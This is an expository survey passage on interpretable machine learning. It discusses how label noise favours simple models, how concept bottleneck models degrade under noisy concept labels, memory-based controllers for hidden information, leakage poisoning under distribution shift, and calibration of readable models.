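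Real systems also face unpredictable disturbances, such as a cloudy afternoon. In *Learning Stochastic Parametric Differentiable Predictive Control Policies*, Drgoňa, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) therefore train on the expected loss under random disturbances. They also replace strict limits with chance constraints, such as keeping the temperature below 26 degrees with at least 95 percent probability. Their three simulated examples include a system with many state variables, but all three have linear dynamics, meaning that doubling an action doubles its effect. These results therefore don't show that the method would work on a strongly nonlinear system such as the atmosphere.

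The method also needs a differentiable model. If there isn't one, researchers can train a neural network to imitate the system and then train the controller by differentiating through that network, as in *Deep Learning Alternative to Explicit Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2020). *Deep Learning Explicit Differentiable Predictive Control Laws for Buildings* (2021) does this for buildings, with physical constraints on the learned model. Because the controller and the model are then both neural networks, less of the system is interpretable than in a hybrid with known equations. Training may also fit the controller to errors in the learned model, which could make it perform worse in the real building.

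AI is making it easier to obtain differentiable versions of existing simulators. Koldunov, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *FESOM2-JAX v1.0*, used language models to translate a global model of the ocean and sea ice from Fortran into differentiable code, and checked each part against the original. In simulations of 1958 to 2019, the two versions' average states were about a hundred times closer to each other than to observations. The translation keeps the equations that oceanographers can already read, and researchers can now train learned parts inside them. They will still have to train over short stretches of simulated time, because the ocean is turbulent too.

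## What noise, hidden information and changing conditions do to readable models

Random noise in outcomes tends to help readable models, because it removes much of the advantage of complicated ones. Other kinds of uncertainty mostly hurt them. Wrong concept labels can ruin a concept bottleneck, hidden information forces a controller to store memories that are hard to read, and unfamiliar data can stop people's corrections from working. A readable model can also lack a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be wrong.

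### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Rudin expected noise to enlarge the set of nearly optimal models. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain how this could happen. Noise here means that the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, as when two people of the same age and with the same record are released and only one is arrested again. The simplest version of the theory flips each yes-or-no label with a probability ρ below one half. A model with an error rate of *e* on the original labels then has an error rate of

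*e*′ = *e*(1 − 2ρ) + ρ

If a mistake counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, the variance of the loss is *e*′(1 − *e*′). With *e* = 10 percent and ρ = 20 percent, the error rate rises from 10 percent to *e*′ = 26 percent, and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

A higher variance makes the error on the training data a poorer guide to the error on new data. Semenova and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every nearly optimal model satisfies

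true error − training error ≤ 2*k*/(3*n*) + √(2σ²*k*/*n*)

where *n* is the number of training examples, σ² the largest variance among these models, and *k* a number that grows with the logarithm of how many such models there are. With *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 10, the limit rises from 4.9 to 6.9 percentage points in the example above. This only limits how large the gap can be and doesn't prove that it grows. But it did grow when the researchers added noise to four real datasets and trained decision trees of a fixed depth.

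An analyst who tests models on held-out data will notice the gap and switch to simpler models. In the experiments, the best tree depth fell as noise increased. A larger share of simpler models is nearly optimal, because complexity adds bad models faster than good ones. With ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 40 full trees of depth 1, 12,960 of depth 2 and about 850 million of depth 3. The proof of this for trees assumes that every leaf of a good tree classifies clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and that some inputs are too uninformative to produce a good tree on their own. Across 19 datasets, the share of nearly optimal models also fell as complexity increased. If many models in a class are nearly optimal, an even simpler class probably contains one too, though this is not guaranteed.

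Noise can also increase the number of nearly optimal models even when the analyst doesn't switch to simpler ones. On 12 datasets, the number of nearly optimal trees rose on average as the researchers flipped more of the labels, up to 25 percent. They acknowledge that the evidence for this link is mostly experimental.

Label noise narrows the measured gap between a simple model and a complicated one, but it doesn't make the simple model better. Suppose a complicated model has an error rate of 5 percent and a simple one 10 percent. If 20 percent of the labels are flipped at random, the rates rise to 23 and 26 percent, and the gap shrinks from five points to three. If the flips reflect randomness in the outcomes themselves, the complicated model's advantage is only three points, but if they are clerical errors, it is still five points better at predicting the true outcomes.

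The same formula shows how much simpler the best model becomes. Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, consider methods that minimise the error rate plus a penalty λ for each leaf of a tree. They prove that noisy labels have the same effect as clean labels with a penalty of

λ / (1 − 2ρ)

With a per-leaf penalty of λ = 0.01 and 30 percent noise, an extra leaf must reduce the error rate by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1 point without noise. On recidivism and credit data, the best trees shrank roughly as predicted, and their accuracy on clean test data stayed stable. The trees were already small, and Boner and colleagues report that 4 to 10 leaves were enough to match black-box models on eight such datasets. The prediction assumes the same noise rate for every case and describes the average over many noisy versions of the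 data, so a single small dataset may behave differently.

### Why language and control may be different

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) limits the argument for simple models to noisy problems. Vision and language are not noisy in this sense, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Rudin notes that very complex networks dominate both fields. But simple models can also do well when there is little noise. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), almost any method works on the MNIST handwritten digits, which have little noise.

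Rudin's description of language fits questions with one right answer better than it fits next-word prediction, because many words can follow the same text. But with enough data, randomness gives little reason to prefer a simple model. If the number of examples rises from 1,000 to a billion and nothing else changes, the second term of the limit above falls from 6 percentage points to 0.006.

Control also differs because a controller's decisions affect the situations it meets next, whereas the theorems cover single predictions on independent examples. The theorems concern which models exist, not whether gradient descent finds them. A large share of good models should make the search easier. If one model in ten is good, 22 random picks have a 90 percent chance of including at least one. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) examines how the share of good models relates to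 the amount of training, including for two-layer networks.

If people know the right rule, building it into a model can protect the model completely against noisy outcome labels. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes models that check whether boards of handwritten digits satisfy a set of constraints. When 30 percent of the training labels for the final answer were wrong, an ordinary network lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy. A concept bottleneck that learned its second stage lost about five, and one with the correct rule built in lost none. The rule was that a board is valid only if it meets every constraint, and because it was fixed in advance, the second stage learned nothing from the faulty labels. This protection doesn't extend to errors in the concept labels.

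### Wrong concept labels

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the damage from label errors on two datasets. CUB contains photos of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as "blue upperparts", and AwA2 covers 50 kinds of animals. They flipped concept labels at random and changed species labels at the same rate. The concept errors alone caused nearly all the damage.

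| Wrong training labels | Bird concepts correct | Bird species correct | Animal concepts correct | Animal species correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

Having 40 percent of labels wrong is extreme, since Semenova and colleagues cite reports of 8 to 38.5 percent in real datasets. But even 10 percent lowered the bird model's performance by 16.6 percentage points.

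Noise damages some concepts much more than others, which the average concept accuracy does not show. At 40 percent noise, the model was right about 98.6 percent of the time on most bird concepts but only 40 percent of the time on the most vulnerable 23 percent of concepts. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most for recognising the bird were all in the vulnerable group.

Rare concepts may be especially vulnerable to label noise. Suppose 100 of 5,000 photos show a bird with a yellow crown. Flipping 40 percent of the labels leaves 60 correct "yes" labels and adds 1,960 false ones, so 97 percent of the photos labelled "yellow crown" don't show one.

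The errors also distort the weights that connect concepts to species. At 40 percent noise, "grey back" lost nearly all its weight in recognising one sparrow, although it had been among the most useful concepts. A person could still read the weights but would be misled about which concepts matter. For the same reason, correcting the concepts during use doesn't fully repair the model. Correcting every concept raised species accuracy to 99.8 percent when the training labels were clean, but accuracy reached only 53.1 percent when they had 40 percent noise.

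Three more flexible designs did much better, with accuracies of 54 to 56 percent at 40 percent noise before any correction. At least two of them pass extra information about the image to the second stage, so some of their accuracy may survive the noise because it doesn't depend on the named concepts.

Park and colleagues tried two remedies for noise. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for parameters at which the loss stays low even if they change slightly. At 20 percent noise, it raised species accuracy from 50.4 to 54.2 percent. Accuracy rose more when a person corrected the concepts the model was least certain about. Ten such corrections raised it to 82.0 percent, compared with 62.1 percent for ten random ones. Combining both remedies gave 85.1 percent at 20 percent noise, but only 12.4 percent at 40 percent noise.

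A different training loss can also reduce the harm from mislabelled concepts. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that samples concept values from the model's own predictions and updates the model only where these differ from the labels. To imitate realistic mistakes, the researchers flipped between 10 and 40 percent of the bird labels, with more errors where the original labeller had been unsure. Accuracy was 79.3 percent with the new loss and 73.3 percent with the usual one.

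They also prove that wrong labels disturb the gradient less under the new loss, but this doesn't really explain its success. If the model gives a label the probability *p*, the usual loss produces an update of size 1 − *p* and the new one an update of size (1 − *p*)². The update shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 for a correct label with *p* = 0.9, but only from 0.9 to 0.81 for a wrong label with *p* = 0.1. The wrong label's update is therefore 81 times the size of the correct label's under the new loss, compared with 9 times under the usual one.

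People can also make mistakes when they correct a model, so a model can treat each correction as evidence instead of accepting it outright. Suppose a model gives "striped wing" a probability of 95 percent, and a user who is right 80 percent of the time says there are no stripes. Accepting the correction would set the probability to zero, but Bayes' rule lowers it only to 83 percent. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests a model that allows for such errors. With 20 percent wrong answers on the bird data, it scored 93.7 on a measure of accuracy over a series of corrections, while the other models scored at most 84.0.

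The second stage can also be made less sensitive to single errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) replaces the usual weighted sum with a comparison between all the concept estimates and a typical pattern for each class. This method was more robust when the researchers corrupted up to half of the estimates, probably because no single concept has a large weight.

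### Rules that need a memory

An outdoor thermometer would have helped the hand-written cooling rule in cool months. But often no sensor can measure the missing information, so the controller has to infer it from what happened earlier.

Suppose that on 20 percent of the days when a room is at 27 degrees, somebody has left a window open. The cooling should run if the window is closed and stay off if it is open. A rule based only on the current temperature has to treat both cases alike, because the thermometer shows 27 degrees in each. The best such rule runs the cooling at 27 degrees, which is wrong on 20 percent of those days.

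Now suppose the controller runs the cooling for an hour and stores whether the temperature fell. With the window open, it fails to fall 80 percent of the time, and with the window closed, 10 percent. After one failure, the probability of an open window is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

After two failures in a row, it is 0.94. Switching off after the first failure is wrong on 12 percent of days instead of 20 percent.

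A belief state is a list of such probabilities, one for each possible hidden situation. The rule can stay short, such as "turn off the cooling if the window is probably open", but its input is the result of a calculation that the reader also has to check. Checking it is easy with one hidden fact, but twenty yes-or-no facts have about a million combinations, each of which needs its own probability. Storing the raw history isn't much better, because a day of hourly yes-or-no results has 16.8 million possible sequences.

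*Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports that decisions with hidden information often require infinite memory, and that many such problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case. Practical controllers therefore use a limited number of memory states. Azeem and colleagues make these controllers easier to read by giving each simple part of the policy a small decision tree and adding a diagram of when to switch trees. In the house, one tree could apply when the window is probably closed and another when it is probably open.

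This method makes the description smaller without reducing performance. However, it translates finished controllers, so it doesn't show that gradient descent can learn readable memories. The memory states may also have numbers instead of names, so somebody would have to work out, for example, that state 2 means "the window is probably open".

Memory can make errors last longer, too. If a detector gives a false alarm in 5 percent of hours, and one alarm switches the controller to another tree, the chance of at least one wrong switch in a day is 71 percent. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses this kind of problem in reward machines, which represent a task as a series of stages and move between them when certain events occur.

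### Readable models of random environments

Another option is to make the model of the environment readable and leave the decisions to a planner. Earlier systems searched for one large program to describe a whole environment, and they struggled beyond simple grid worlds. *PoE-World* (2025) combines many small programs by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose one program gives an 80 percent chance that an enemy in a game moves left rather than right, and another gives 60 percent. Multiplying gives 0.48 for left and 0.08 for right, which rescale to an 86 percent chance of left. The system can learn from a brief demonstration of complex Atari games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, and can handle randomness and hidden information.

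OneLife, the system in *One Life to Learn* (2025), learns from a single episode of unguided exploration. It represents the environment as many small programs, called laws, and adjusts their weights to fit its observations.

Gradient descent can play only a small part in systems that model an environment with weighted laws written as programs. It can adjust continuous numbers, such as the weights, but a separate program synthesizer has to write the laws. These systems are therefore better evidence that readable models can describe uncertain environments than that gradient descent can discover such models. Each law may be short, but a reader still has to consider how the laws combine.

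### Correcting concepts on unfamiliar data

When conditions change after training, concept models may have an advantage because people can correct the concepts the model gets wrong. For example, a doctor could do this for a grainy X-ray that they can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested this by adding black and white specks to test images and then replacing the model's concept estimates with the true values.

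Correcting the concepts in a plain concept bottleneck model can remove the effect of image noise. After all the concepts were corrected on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.3 percent on both clean and noisy images, because the image no longer affects the answer once a person has set every concept. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single value, and noise can still affect their answers after correction. With every concept corrected, one concept embedding model reached 90.6 percent on clean images but only 75.3 percent on noisy ones.

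The lists contain extra information about the image, and correcting a concept doesn't remove it. On familiar images this leakage improves accuracy, but on noisy images it can cause errors in the second stage, a problem Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call "leakage poisoning".

Avoiding leakage altogether is costly if the list of concepts is incomplete. When the bird model had only a quarter of its concepts, the plain bottleneck was right 56.5 percent of the time on ordinary images, and the concept embedding model 74.4 percent. The researchers' own design, MixCEM, tries to avoid having to choose between the two. It represents a concept by

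fixed part + (1 − *H*) × image-dependent part

where *H* measures how uncertain the concept estimate is, from 0 to 1. At a probability of 99 percent, the model keeps about 92 percent of the image-dependent part. At 50 percent, it keeps nothing.

On animal photos with a tenth of the concepts, full correction raised MixCEM's accuracy on noisy images from 16.7 to 83.7 percent. On clean images, it reached 98.0 percent. MixCEM did much better than earlier models with leakage, but it needed correction to be of much use on the noisy images. An expert can't correct a concept that the noise has made unrecognisable to them too. The design also relies on the model being uncertain about unfamiliar images, so the leakage remains when the model is confidently wrong.

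Correction may be unnecessary if software can find the concepts that fail. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He et al., 2025) identifies two kinds of failure on medical images from a new source. Useful concepts get values that are too low, and confusing concepts become active by mistake. The method strengthens the useful concepts and masks the confusing ones without retraining the model.

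Rule models can fail just as badly when conditions change, but people can sometimes predict how these models will fail, as they did with the small decision tree that had learned to follow a wall.

### Readable estimates and reliable probabilities

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that events it gives a 70 percent chance occur about 70 percent of the time. A readable model isn't necessarily calibrated. A crisp rule gives no probability, and a soft rule's output of 0.73 may only mean that a room is one degree above a temperature threshold. Probabilistic logic can calculate exactly from its inputs and still give a bad probability if the neural network that estimates those inputs is wrong. Conversely, the spread of NeuralGCM's weather forecasts matched their errors, although nobody can read its network.

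Probabilistic concept bottlenecks, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, are meant to combine the two qualities. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) explains that they represent each concept by a probability distribution and carry the uncertainty through to the final prediction. This matters for the cooling controller with a camera, which cooled if its score, 2 × (someone is home) + 1.5 × (sun on the windows) − 2, was positive. If both estimates are 0.5, the score is −0.25 and the controller leaves the cooling off. But if the two concepts are independent, four situations are equally likely, and the cooling should run in the one where someone is home and the sun is on the windows. Carrying the uncertainty through therefore gives a 25 percent chance that "off" is wrong.

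In tests by Penaloza and colleagues, a probabilistic bottleneck model was slightly more accurate than a standard one on birds (76.6 against 75.3 percent) but less accurate on animals (86.0 against 90.0 percent). Its uncertainty estimates were not very informative. In one example, the standard model gave a probability near 1 that a white-bellied bird in a photo had a white belly. When the researchers covered the bird, that probability fell to nearly 0, as if the feature were absent rather than hidden. The probabilistic model's uncertainty changed little when they cropped the photo.

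The model trained with the new loss gave more sensible probabilities. For "white underparts", it gave 71 percent in the original photo, 84 percent in a close-up and 53 percent with the bird covered. But 71 percent is low for a belly in plain view, which may be because the new loss pulls probabilities toward the middle. If a label is correct 90 percent of the time, training with the usual loss settles at a probability of 0.9. With the new loss, it settles where 0.9(1 − *p*)² = 0.1*p*², which gives *p* = 0.75. The model's uncertainty may therefore help people decide which concepts to check first, but its probabilities don't match how often a label is correct.

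Which concepts a model should use can also be uncertain. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* describes BC-LLM, a 2026 method that has a language model propose and label concepts, then uses Bayesian statistics to choose among them.

MixCEM adjusts its concept probabilities after training so that they better reflect its uncertainty. But an adjustment based on familiar data may not work when conditions change. For example, if a cooling controller's estimates of whether someone is home are calibrated during the working week, they may be far too confident during a holiday.
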